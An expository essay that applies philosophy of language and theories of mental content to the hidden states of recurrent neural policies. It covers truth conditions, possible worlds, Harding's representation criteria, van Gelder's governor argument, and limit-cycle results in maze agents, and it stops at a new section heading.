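# Meaning and reference in the hidden states of recurrent policies

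## Hidden states, and what philosophers of language mean by meaning

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses actions step by step and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Engineers use such networks to control robots and play games when the sensors or the screen show only part of the situation. The hidden state holds everything the network retains from earlier steps, and researchers often describe it in the language of meaning, writing that it represents the distance to a wall or encodes a belief about where an opponent is hiding. Philosophers of language have worked out what such verbs involve when the subject is a word or a sentence. A word can refer to a thing, while a sentence has conditions under which it is true and can be false. Judging whether any of this applies to a hidden state takes some knowledge of both machine learning and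 philosophy of language.

### Recurrent policies and the belief state

At step t the network receives an observation o(t), combines it with the hidden state from the step before, and produces a new hidden state:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t))

A second function, the readout, maps h(t) to an action. Training adjusts the weights in both functions so that the actions earn more reward, and usually nobody specifies what h should contain. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) uses a typical agent of this kind. At each step, the agent takes an observation and its memory vector from the previous step, and outputs an estimated value for each possible action and a new memory vector.

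Two designs for f are common. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the cell state, which counts here as part of the hidden state. Its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the previous state and the new observation, set how much of the cell state to keep, overwrite and pass on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only one vector, and its main gate sets the proportions in which it mixes the old vector with a newly computed candidate.

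Memory is useful when the environment is partially observable, meaning that a single observation is rarely enough to determine the environment's state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, mention noisy sensors, measurement delays and missing data as causes. A policy without memory must respond the same way to the same observation, even if what came before calls for a different response.

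The best use of the past has an exact form. Let x(t) be the true state of the environment and u(t) the action at step t. The belief state is the probability distribution over x(t) given everything observed and done so far:

b(t) = p(x(t) | o(1), …, o(t), u(1), …, u(t−1))

Bayes' rule updates it in two moves. First, work out where each possible old state would have led under the last action. Then multiply the probability of each resulting state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescale so that the total is 1. The new belief state therefore depends only on the old one, the last action and the new observation, which is nearly the form of the recurrent update. (The last action is itself a function of h(t−1), unless the policy chooses partly at random, in which case the network needs the action as an extra input.)

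A policy that acts on the belief state can do as well as one that acts on the full history. Leeftink and colleagues trace this result to Karl Åström's work of 1965. Suppose that x is complete, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Then, given the probabilities of the present states, the earlier history does not affect the probability of any future state, observation or reward. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore have the same best continuation, so a policy can treat them alike.

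The belief state suffices, but a trained network may not contain it. Leeftink and colleagues argue that a hidden state needs to hold only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. They identify this part with the gradient of the value function, which measures how much the best achievable outcome would change if the state of the environment were slightly different. Their experiment suggests that trained networks may not encode even this part. On a stabilization task where they could compute the correct gradients numerically, most networks trained on reward alone did not encode the gradient beyond what a linear readout could already get from the environment's state. Nearly all did when training included an objective that encouraged them to encode it.

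One of their derivations bears more directly on meaning. It assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, so the belief state reduces to a best estimate x̂ of the true state plus a fixed spread. In this setting, the hidden state that supports optimal control can be h = Px̂, where the matrix P comes from the costs and the dynamics. P is invertible in their derivation, so x̂ can be recovered from h. The same vector is therefore both an estimate of the state, in different coordinates, and a measure of how costly that state is, and the mathematics does not determine which of the two it is about.

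### Reference, sense and truth conditions

The classical theory of meaning starts with the German logician Gottlob Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) introduces his notion of reference through names. The sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false. Only the names differ, so the difference in truth must come from the men they stand for. It is therefore natural to take the reference of a name to be the object it stands for. The reference of a predicate such as "is a Democrat" is then a function that takes an object and returns true or false.

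Meaning involves more than reference. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, yet a person may know that she is looking at one without knowing that she is looking at the other. Frege attributed the difference to sense, the way an expression presents what it refers to. W. V. Quine gave another example. If the animals with hearts ("cordates") are exactly the animals with kidneys ("renates"), the two words apply to the same creatures. But "All cordates are renates" is a zoological claim, while "All cordates are cordates" is trivial, and a person may believe the trivial sentence while having no opinion on the other. The same problem arises in a cruder form in networks. If two properties always occur together during training, a state that responds to one also responds to the other, and a list of the times it was active does not distinguish between them.

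For whole sentences the central notion is that of truth conditions, the ways the world could be under which the sentence would be true. The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, set a test for any definition of truth. It must imply, for each sentence of the language, an equivalence of this kind:

"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

In the equivalence "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the left side names a sentence and the right side uses it to talk about snow, so the equivalence connects a string of words to the color of snow. Tarski held that the problem of defining truth is precise only for a language whose structure someone has specified exactly, including its basic vocabulary and the rule for what counts as a sentence. This condition is awkward for anyone who interprets networks. But he applied "true" to sentences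 largely for convenience, and he allowed that the notion might later extend to other kinds of objects.

Donald Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, based a theory of meaning on Tarski's test. He argued that a theory that yields the right equivalence for every sentence of a language gives the meanings of those sentences, because giving a sentence's truth conditions is one way of giving its meaning. The theory has to do this from finite resources, since people learn a finite number of words and can then understand sentences they have never encountered. Frege had explained this ability by saying that we construct the sense of a sentence from parts that correspond to its words. The principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement is called compositionality.

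Davidson illustrates this with the name "Annette" and the phrase "the father of", which can be put in front of any term, any number of times. Two rules determine what each of the infinitely many resulting expressions refers to. "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" followed by a term refers to the father of whoever the term refers to. So "the father of the father of Annette" refers to her paternal grandfather. Neither rule assigns an object to "the father of" itself. For Davidson, a part needs no meaning beyond the systematic difference it makes to the wholes in which it occurs, and one could say the same of a single unit in a network.

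Davidson himself raised an obvious objection to this approach. The equivalence "'Snow is white' is true if, and only if, grass is green" holds, because both halves are true, yet it seems to get the meaning of "Snow is white" wrong. He answered that one odd equivalence doesn't count against a theory that gives correct results for every sentence on the basis of its structure. If such a theory did yield the line about grass, he held, it would still have captured everything essential to the idea of meaning, but it is hard to see how one could yield it. "Snow" and "white" recur in other sentences, and the theory would get those sentences wrong. This is a good answer for English, but it depends entirely on recurring parts, and a hidden state may have none that anyone has identified. An interpreter who has paired a vector with grass instead of snow may then find no related sentences that expose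 the error.

### Propositions as sets of possible worlds

A partial remedy is to look beyond the actual world. Grass could have been blue while snow stayed white, and then the two halves of the faulty equivalence would have differed in truth value. Possible-worlds semantics builds this comparison into the definition of a proposition, the usual term for what a sentence expresses and what a person believes. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. David Lewis held that other worlds are universes as real as this one. Robert Stalnaker's *Possible Worlds* (1976) defends the milder view that they are only ways the world might have been, which is enough for the definition. In an earlier essay, Stalnaker had explained a proposition as a function from possible worlds to truth values. *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks, 2007) points out that such a function is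 equivalent to the set of worlds at which it returns "true".

Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion* gives an example with three possible worlds, in which the teacher of a certain philosophy class is Ted Sider, Rachael Briggs and Crispin Wright, respectively. The proposition that the teacher is over 50 is true only in the third world, and the proposition that the teacher is male is true in the first and third. On this account, to know which proposition a sentence expresses is to know in which worlds it is true and in which it is false.

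The truth of many sentences depends on more than a possible world. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, evaluated sentences at an index, which contains a world, a time, a place, a speaker and other features of context. "Here there are tigers" is true at some places and false at others. Hidden states depend on context in a similar way. The same vector can occur in thousands of separate episodes, and if it concerns the location of a goal at all, it concerns a different goal each time, so it can be true or false only relative to an episode and a step within it.

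A well-known problem with the set-of-worlds account is that it treats propositions true at exactly the same worlds as one proposition. Lewis thought it absurd to say that all tautologies have the same meaning, and he concluded that a function of this sort captures only part of a meaning. Speaks derives a worse result for belief. If Q follows necessarily from P, then "P" and "P and Q" are true at the same worlds, so whoever believes one believes the other. If believing a conjunction includes believing each half of it, everyone believes every necessary consequence of everything they believe, which is plainly false of people. Scott Soames (2023), in *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, rejects both this account and its older rival, the view of Frege and Bertrand Russell that propositions are structured wholes. Stalnaker accepted that necessarily equivalent propositions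 are identical. He thought this followed from a plausible view of belief and desire as dispositions that show themselves in rational behaviour, and Stalnaker (1990) was still defending a coarse-grained conception of content.

The coarse account seems the better starting point for hidden states. The objections to it rely mostly on sentences that are worded differently but true in the same possible worlds, and a vector has no wording. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) makes a related point about the map-like representation of places in a mouse's brain. Such a map can be true or false even though it is not built like a sentence, and one can specify its content as a set of possible worlds or perhaps as a spatial structure.

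A belief state fits this scheme less neatly, because a proposition sorts the ways the world could be into two groups, whereas a belief state gives each of them a weight. If the weight on rain is 0.25 and it rains, it would be odd to call the weight false. The usual treatment, which Chalmers follows, assigns the number to the attitude. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain has a graded attitude to the ordinary proposition that it will rain, and the proposition, not the credence, is true or false. An interpreter of a hidden state therefore has to decide how much of the vector represents the content and how much represents the degree of confidence in it.

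### What a meaning is, and why a thing has it

Lewis distinguished the description of languages as abstract systems that connect symbols with aspects of the world from the description of the psychological and social facts that make one such system the language of a particular population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of the first kind semantic and theories of the second kind metasemantic, and illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She may record which acts count as rude in a distant community. She may also ask what facts about a community give it one code of manners rather than another, which a list of rude acts would not explain.

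The same division applies to representations that are not words. An interpretation of a hidden state gives a semantics for it by assigning contents to its values, for instance that a certain vector is true exactly when the door ahead is locked. A theory of content explains which facts give a state its content, such as what usually causes the state, what training selected it for, or something else. People who interpret networks tend to offer a semantics and leave the theory of content implicit. But the two constrain each other, because a proposed content is hard to defend if no facts about the network could have given the state that content.

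A label can easily be mistaken for a semantic theory. Lewis criticised linguists who analysed English sentences by attaching "semantic markers" to them. He objected that the markers were only symbols in another language, which he called Markerese, and that a person could know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. A researcher who labels a unit "goal detector" has likewise supplied only a marker. To give a semantics for the unit, she also has to state the conditions under which its activity would be correct.

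### What words have and hidden states lack

Davidson could easily test a theory of meaning for English because the theory's readers already understood English and could tell whether "Snow is white" is true just when snow is white. Nobody understands a hidden state in that way before interpreting it, and unlike a word, it has no speaker who can be asked what it means.

The meanings of words also depend on convention. English speakers could have used "snow" for grass, and the word means snow, roughly, because they use it for snow and expect others to do so. Hidden-state vectors don't depend on any such convention. If we renumber the units of a recurrent network and rearrange its weights to match, the entries of every hidden state appear in a new order, but the network behaves exactly as before. Any significance the third entry has comes from the weights around it and the environment in which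 the network runs.

Words also have a grammar, whereas a hidden state of 64 units is a point in a continuous 64-dimensional space. No rule divides these points into well-formed and ill-formed ones, or splits a single point into a subject and a predicate. Patterns that work somewhat like words may exist in the space, but the investigator has to find them and show that the network itself combines them as parts. Until she does, she hasn't met Tarski's demand for an exactly specified structure and can't use Davidson's reply about snow and grass.

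Messages between trained agents are an intermediate case between language and the hidden states of a single policy. Andreas and colleagues trained agents to cooperate by passing each other vectors, for instance two cars crossing an intersection without seeing each other. They called the resulting code "neuralese" and described it as a protocol of "unstructured, real-valued recurrent state vectors". It has no written grammar, but it has a sender and a receiver, and training fits the two to each other much as a convention would. Even so, they noted that the cars might be sending their exact coordinates or only signaling when they enter and leave the intersection, and either is compatible with a safe crossing. A single recurrent policy also lacks a separate receiver, unless one counts the network at each step as the receiver of what it computed at the previous step.

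Hidden states may mean something even though they don't belong to a language. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, without speaking any language, though he grants that it takes work to define the conditions for such a state. But the thermostat's meaning may come from the manufacturer who marked its scale, and nobody marked a scale for a hidden state that came out of training. A hidden state can still have truth conditions if these are understood as a set of possible worlds, which requires neither a speaker nor a grammar. However, the ordinary explanation of why a sign has the truth conditions it has doesn't carry over to hidden states, so the theory of content has more to explain.

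### The corridor example

A policy with a single hidden unit is enough to make these questions definite. An agent stands in a corridor, and a goal that it cannot see lies to its left or to its right, each with probability 1/2. Three signals follow, one per step. Each is +1 (left) or −1 (right), and each is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other two. The unit starts at 0 and adds the signals up:

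h(0) = 0, h(t) = h(t−1) + o(t)

After the third signal, the policy turns left if h is positive and right if it is negative. Three odd numbers cannot sum to zero, so there are no ties.

| Signals received, in any order | Final value of h | Action |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +3 | turn left |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1 | turn left |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | turn right |
| −1, −1, −1 | −3 | turn right |

Suppose the goal is on the left and the signals are +1, −1, +1. The unit's value goes from 1 to 0 to 1, and the policy turns left and reaches the goal. If the goal is in the same place but the signals are −1, +1, −1, the unit ends at −1 and the policy turns away from the goal. In both runs the unit receives only numbers, and its arithmetic does not contain the words "left" or "right".

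## Choosing a theory of what gives a state its content

If the value of the corridor unit is about the goal, a theory of content has to explain what connects the two, because the unit's arithmetic alone does not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They also distinguish the vehicle, the pattern of activity that carries a content, from the content itself, and note that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. In the corridor example, the vehicle is a number, such as +1. Its content might be that the goal is on the left, that most of the signals were +1, or that the agent should turn left. Philosophers have defended several kinds of theory that favour different candidates, and an interpreter needs different evidence for each.

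### Information and use

Smoke carries information about fire, and Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this relation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the signal, is 1. No value of the corridor unit meets this standard for the goal's location. If h ends at +1, the probability that the goal is on the left is 0.8, and if h ends at +3, it is 64/65, or about 0.985. A final value of +1 does guarantee that exactly two of the three signals were +1. Applied strictly, Dretske's definition makes the unit's content a fact about the signals.

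If a state's content were simply the information it carries under this definition, that content could also never be false. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that information in this sense is factive, meaning that nothing can carry the information that p unless p is true. They add that other notions of information need not be factive. Mutual information, for instance, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure the corridor unit does carry information about the goal, but it carries even more about the coming turn, which it determines completely.

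Neuroscientists face the same surplus of correlations. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Their activity also correlates with the direction the animal is about to move, but neuroscientists take them to represent location. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* uses this case to argue that nobody thinks a neuron represents whatever it correlates with most, and that talk of representation always privileges some correlations over others. To choose among them, Dretske's later book, *Explaining Behavior* (1988), proposes that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his account, a state acquires this function when learning gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates.

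Use theories, also called functional role theories, base a state's content on what the state brings about. Ned Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) is a standard text. In Chalmers's formulation, a state represents X roughly when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Evidence for this must come from interventions, because an interpreter has to change the state to learn what depends on it. After the third signal, +1 and +3 have the same effect in the corridor, so on a pure use theory they have the same content, although they indicate the goal's side with different reliability. Use theories also don't settle whether that content is "the goal is on the left" or "turn left".

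Chalmers describes an experiment on a language model that relies almost entirely on use. Researchers located the activations responsible for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and altered the network there so that it answered "Rome". The altered network then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the change affected more than one phrase. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would do both, so Chalmers concludes that the method seems not to have found a robust representation of the proposition. He reports that many philosophers believe neither information nor use is enough alone. Information seems to work for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate.

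### Training history and structure

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) ties content to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. For Millikan, a state's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer, the mechanism that acts on the state, to succeed in the way that explains why the consumer exists. Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) instead ties content to what selection shaped the state's producer to respond to. The standard example of their disagreement is the frog that snaps at flies. On Millikan's theory the frog's visual state is about food, whereas on Neander's it is about something small, dark and moving.

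Training can play the role of evolution for a network. Suppose training produced the corridor policy by rewarding it for reaching the goal. The readout is the consumer, and turning left earns reward only if the goal is on the left. On Millikan's theory, a positive final value therefore means the goal is on the left. If h ends at +1 and the goal is on the right, the state is false. On Neander's theory the content is less obvious, because the unit responds to the goal only by responding to the signals.

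Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines information, use and history. As Harding (2023) summarises the account in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. This gives a reason to prefer the goal over the coming turn as the unit's content, even though the unit correlates better with the turn. The turn is part of the behaviour to be explained, and the unit's correlation with the goal explains why the turn succeeds.

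All theories of this kind imply that networks with the same weights can differ in content because of how they got those weights. The definition of the corridor policy doesn't mention training, and its weights could have come about in several ways. If training had rewarded agreement with the majority of the signals, wherever the goal was, the unit would be about the signals. If a random initialisation had produced the same weights, the unit would have no content. These networks would match in every activation and every action, and many philosophers find it hard to accept that their states could differ in meaning. But the dependence on history has a practical advantage, because developers usually know which reward they used and which environments they trained on. Harding mentions the argument that task functions are easier to specify for trained systems than for organisms, since training optimises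 an explicit objective.

She also lists complications. Language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it is unclear whether what they pick up from a prompt, without any change to their weights, counts as stabilised by learning. The same problem arises for recurrent policies that adapt to a new environment by changing only their hidden states.

According to theories of structural correspondence, states get their content from a match between the relations among them and the relations among the things they represent, not from their history. Robert Cummins defended one such theory in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defended another in *Notes toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004). A map represents a city because distances on the paper mirror distances between places, regardless of how the ink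 got there. For a network, the evidence is whether states that lie close together correspond to similar situations.

The corridor unit has such a structure. Each increase of 1 in h quadruples the odds that the goal is on the left, so equal distances between values correspond to equal ratios of odds. But the final values −3, −1, +1 and +3 map the number of positive signals, from 0 to 3, equally well. In reverse order, they also map the odds that the goal is on the right, with every distance preserved. Structure can show that a set of states is suited to represent a range of situations, but something else has to determine which range they represent and which end corresponds to left.

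### Interpreting the whole agent

Davidson and Lewis approached content by interpreting the whole agent, Davidson in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and Lewis in a 1974 reply with the same title. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind. Chalmers quotes his statement of the problem: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence.

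This approach relies heavily on constraints on what makes sense as a mind. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that he believe roughly what someone with his evidence ought to believe. A left turn in the corridor makes sense if the agent believes that the goal is on the left and wants to reach it, but equally well if it believes that the goal is on the right and wants to avoid it. The requirement about evidence rules out the second interpretation, because no reasonable agent would conclude that the goal is on the right when two signals out of three indicated "left".

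On this approach, the agent has the beliefs, and a hidden state has content only through its role in them. A second corridor policy could store the three signals in three separate units and turn the way most of them indicate. It would behave exactly like the one-unit policy, so Davidson's interpreter must ascribe the same beliefs to both and cannot assign a meaning to any single unit. Lewis's interpreter may also examine the units themselves.

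Chalmers adds a version for machines, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's task was hypothetical because nobody has complete physical knowledge of a person, but Chalmers thinks we can have near-complete knowledge of a network's algorithm. His project, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or being 80 per cent sure that something is the case. Identifying active concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Similarly, if it represents the proposition that a war has broken out, that might be something it believes or something it aims at.

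His test case for the project is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's attitudes, or as many of them as possible. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests logging only active judgments or the most significant attitudes. After the corridor policy receives the signals +1, −1 and +1, its log could record a credence of 0.8 that the goal is on the left, the aim of reaching the goal, and a left turn.

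Only one of these attitudes corresponds to anything in h. The aim of reaching the goal is the same at every step of every run, and no value of the unit represents it. Chalmers locates active attitudes in a network's activations and standing ones in its weights, and this aim is a standing one. An interpreter who studies only hidden states will therefore miss it, unless the policy pursues different goals at different times and has to store the current one in h.

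Chalmers defines generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind, consciousness or understanding. This is his answer to the many people who would object that a network has no mind and so believes nothing. It seems a reasonable way to keep the debate about machine minds out of the analysis of a maze-running policy. But the definition is so broad that even his thermostat can have these attitudes, so an interpreter has to show that ascribing one to a policy explains something. Chalmers also concedes that the project would ideally draw on a complete theory of content, which nobody has.

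### Harding's three criteria

For a trained policy, a theory like Shea's seems the best starting point. It can support the reading that a state represents the goal rather than the signals, it allows for error, and developers can usually supply the evidence it requires. An interpreter need not wait for philosophers to agree on the theory. Harding turned three conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for neural networks.

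In Harding's setting, an encoder maps an input s to an activation vector h(s), and a decoder maps h(s) to an output. The task D is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, and Z is a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. The activations over the whole task, written h(D), represent Z if they carry information about Z, if the system uses this information to perform the task, and if h(s) could in principle misrepresent Z for some input. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

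For a recurrent policy, the scheme needs adjusting so that the encoder is everything up to step t and the decoder is the readout at step t plus all later steps. In a maze, an action also changes what the agent observes next, so h(t) affects later steps partly through the environment.

| Criterion | What an interpreter has to show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state varies with the proposed content | Train a probe to predict the content from the hidden state |
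| Use | The policy acts on this variation | Change the hidden state and observe whether the action changes to suit the new content |
| Possible misrepresentation | The state can occur when its content is false, and the falsity explains a failure | Pair the same state with different worlds to find its truth conditions, then examine the runs in which they do not hold |

A state can pass the first test and fail the second. If the corridor policy had another unit that stored the first signal, and the weight from this unit to the readout were zero, the unit would agree with the goal's side in 80 per cent of runs. A probe would therefore find information about the goal in it, yet deleting it would change nothing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that researchers often conflate the claim that a network forms a representation from which a probe can read a property with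 the logically distinct claim that later computation uses that representation.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In her example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The corridor run that ended at −1 with the goal on the left has a similar explanation. The unit's content was that the goal was on the right, which was false.

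Other philosophers have revised her list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making representation relative to a task, because attributions then become less general and explain less. This objection matters little for a policy that performs only one task, but more for one that plays many games with the same hidden units. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds coherence and uniformity to the criteria of accuracy and use. Coherence would require, for instance, that a state that assigns "left" a probability of 0.8 also assigns "right" a probability of 0.2. Neither work includes misrepresentation as a separate criterion.

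### The governor and the case against contents

A sceptic may grant all of this and still doubt that contents explain anything. The classic statement of this doubt is Tim van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), whose main example is James Watt's governor for steam engines. A spindle, geared to the engine's flywheel, carries two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. This keeps the engine at a nearly constant speed under changing loads.

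An engineer could solve the same problem with a device that measures the speed, compares the result with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve, over and over. In such a device some symbol would stand for the speed. Van Gelder argued that nothing in Watt's governor does. Its behaviour follows from an equation for the angle φ of the arms:

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r dφ/dt

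Here ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on φ. Together, the two equations predict everything the governor does.

Van Gelder rejected the obvious reply that the angle represents the speed because it rises and falls with it. He held that correlation is not enough for representation, and that this correlation is weaker than it looks. When the arms are at rest, both derivatives are zero and the equation reduces to cos φ = g/(l(nω)²), which pairs each angle with exactly one speed, but while the arms are moving, the same angle can occur at many speeds. He concluded that angle and speed continuously shape each other, and that "represents" is too simple a word for this relation. *What else could it be?* (2010), a summary of his paper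 on a psychology blog, goes further and dismisses mental representation on the grounds that nobody knows what a representation is and that the arguments for it tend to be weak.

William Bechtel disagreed, holding that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the speed of the flywheel. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* he argued that the deeper difference between dynamical and other research is the kind of explanation it offers, which can supplement the usual kind. Harding's criteria seem to support him on whether the angle is a representation. The angle carries information about the speed, the valve responds to the angle, and a jammed hinge would hold the arms at the wrong angle for the actual speed. But even if the governor meets the criteria, that doesn't answer van Gelder, who could agree to call the angle a representation and ask what doing so adds to the two equations.

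The argument from coupling doesn't apply to the corridor example, because the signals there don't depend on anything the agent does. As a result, h and the goal don't affect each other as angle and speed do in the governor. Most recurrent policies are closer to the governor, because their actions determine what they observe next.

### Limit cycles in recurrent policies

Li, Wu and colleagues are not sceptics, but their paper *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) provides much of what a sceptic would need for such policies. They trained agents on 10 × 10 mazes, where an agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and on video games from the Procgen collection, such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper. The networks were plain recurrent networks, GRUs, and Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state from step to step. Some learned by a gradient-based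 method and others by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights. An agent played the same level several times in a row, returning to the start after each success but keeping its hidden state, so it could explore at first and then repeat a good route.

Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop, returning after each period to within about 0.00001 of where it began. To measure stability, Li and colleagues ran the system twice, the second time with a tiny disturbance, and tracked the separation δ(t) between the two runs. Their indicator is the average of log(δ(t+1)/δ(t)) over 1,000 steps, which is negative if the runs converge and positive if they drift apart. Values clustered below zero for trained policies and lay above zero for random networks. A stable closed loop is called a limit cycle. Recovery from a disturbance took much longer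 in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving opponents keep changing what the agent sees.

In the corridor example the indicator is exactly 0, since a disturbance of 0.1 in h remains 0.1 at every later step. A running total has to behave like this, because if disturbances gradually decayed, the unit would lose old signals too. The maze agents can store information in another way, by staying on one loop instead of another.

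Li and colleagues propose an explanation for the loops that makes no reference to the states' contents. Suppose that in some region of hidden-state space, each update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most c < 1, as long as both receive the same observation. If the same T observations recur in every episode, one episode multiplies the distance by at most c^T. A map that shrinks all distances by such a factor has exactly one fixed point, so every state in the region converges to the same loop. A loop must also produce the actions that lead to those observations. When the researchers started the policy from 100,000 random hidden states and replayed a recorded sequence of observations, many states settled into stable loops, but most of these loops produced wrong actions and could not have sustained themselves in the real maze.

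Li and colleagues then compared the loops with behaviour. They turned each route into an image that is brightest along the path and summarised each loop by its centre. They compared the images with the centres using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further, independent pairs. The first ten pairs all correlated above 0.7. The distances between loops also correlated with the distances between the corresponding routes, at 0.95 for mazes and at 0.85 and 0.75 for two kinds of network playing Jumper. Li and colleagues conclude from such results that recurrent policies organise information into "semantically meaningful representations".

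By the theories above, part of this phrase is justified. The correlations are evidence of information, and the matching distances are the kind of structure that Cummins and O'Brien and Opie have in mind. There is also good evidence of use, though only for one type of maze agent. These agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a route when they started with an empty memory, but about 50 when they started with a hidden state taken from a finished loop. They still needed about 50 when the researchers randomised all of that state except the directions that correlated best with behaviour. When the researchers randomised only those directions, the agents again needed about 250.

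The control for the correlations is weaker because it used random vectors that did not depend on the observations. These vectors were adjusted so that the readout chose the right actions, and their correlations collapsed after three pairs. Similar routes often produce similar observations, so an untrained network with weights small enough to be stable might show some of the same geometry if it received the same inputs. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would show how much of the match comes from learning.

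"Semantically" is harder to justify. Li and colleagues matched loops with the agent's own routes and discarded every loop whose actions did not reproduce its route, so no remaining loop could be wrong about its route. A good route depends on the walls and the goal, so the loops presumably carry information about these too, but the experiments do not distinguish a state that means "the goal is in that corner" from one that means "go up, then right". The researchers also give no conditions under which a loop would be false or, if it is an instruction, under which the agent would have failed to carry it out. Without such conditions, "semantically meaningful" is a label of the kind Lewis criticised as Markerese.

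### What an interpretation has to explain

Chalmers accepts that one could in principle predict everything a network does without mentioning representations, and that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better. But he thinks such an explanation would be hard for people to follow, would not show why the system acted as it did, and might miss generalisations. The difficulty of following it has more to do with human limits than with the network. The other two objections need an example before they count against van Gelder.

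An interpretation cannot be more accurate than the network's own update equations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the network's at each layer, and the update equations match them perfectly. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that understanding comes from compression, meaning a description short enough to grasp that still yields new predictions. An interpretation can therefore provide more understanding than the equations, even if it is less faithful.

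Success rates do not decide the matter. The corridor policy reaches the goal in 89.6 per cent of runs, and deriving that figure requires knowing how reliable the signals are as well as the unit's arithmetic. But a sceptic can add the goal and the signals to the model, treating policy and environment as one dynamical system as Li and colleagues do, and calculate the figure without using the word "represents". She still lacks a single description that covers both the one-unit policy and the policy that stores three signals separately. Their equations differ, but both policies turn to the side where their signals make the goal more likely to be. Someone who knows this can predict what a third design will do with five signals before seeing its weights.

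*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* offers a more modest defence of representational language, arguing that it can help scientists build and understand causal models even if nobody settles what the property of being a representation is. That defence is enough for an engineer who writes "goal on the left" beside a unit to keep track of it, but someone who claims that the unit's state is true or false needs more, because that claim attributes a property to the state.

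A single experiment in the maze could show the difference. Suppose an interpreter claims that a certain loop means that the goal is in the north-east corner. She implants a state from that loop in an agent that starts from a different cell, in a maze where the goal has moved. If she is right, the agent should at first head for the north-east corner by whatever moves lead there, and fail to find the goal because the state is false. If the loop stores only a sequence of moves, the agent should repeat those moves and end up somewhere else. A sceptic with the weights could get the same answer by simulating the run, but would need a new simulation for every new maze. The interpretation gives the sceptic a reason to adopt it only if it predicts some such cases in advance, because it then explains together results that the equations yield only one simulation at a time.

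## Estimating what a hidden state indicates about the world

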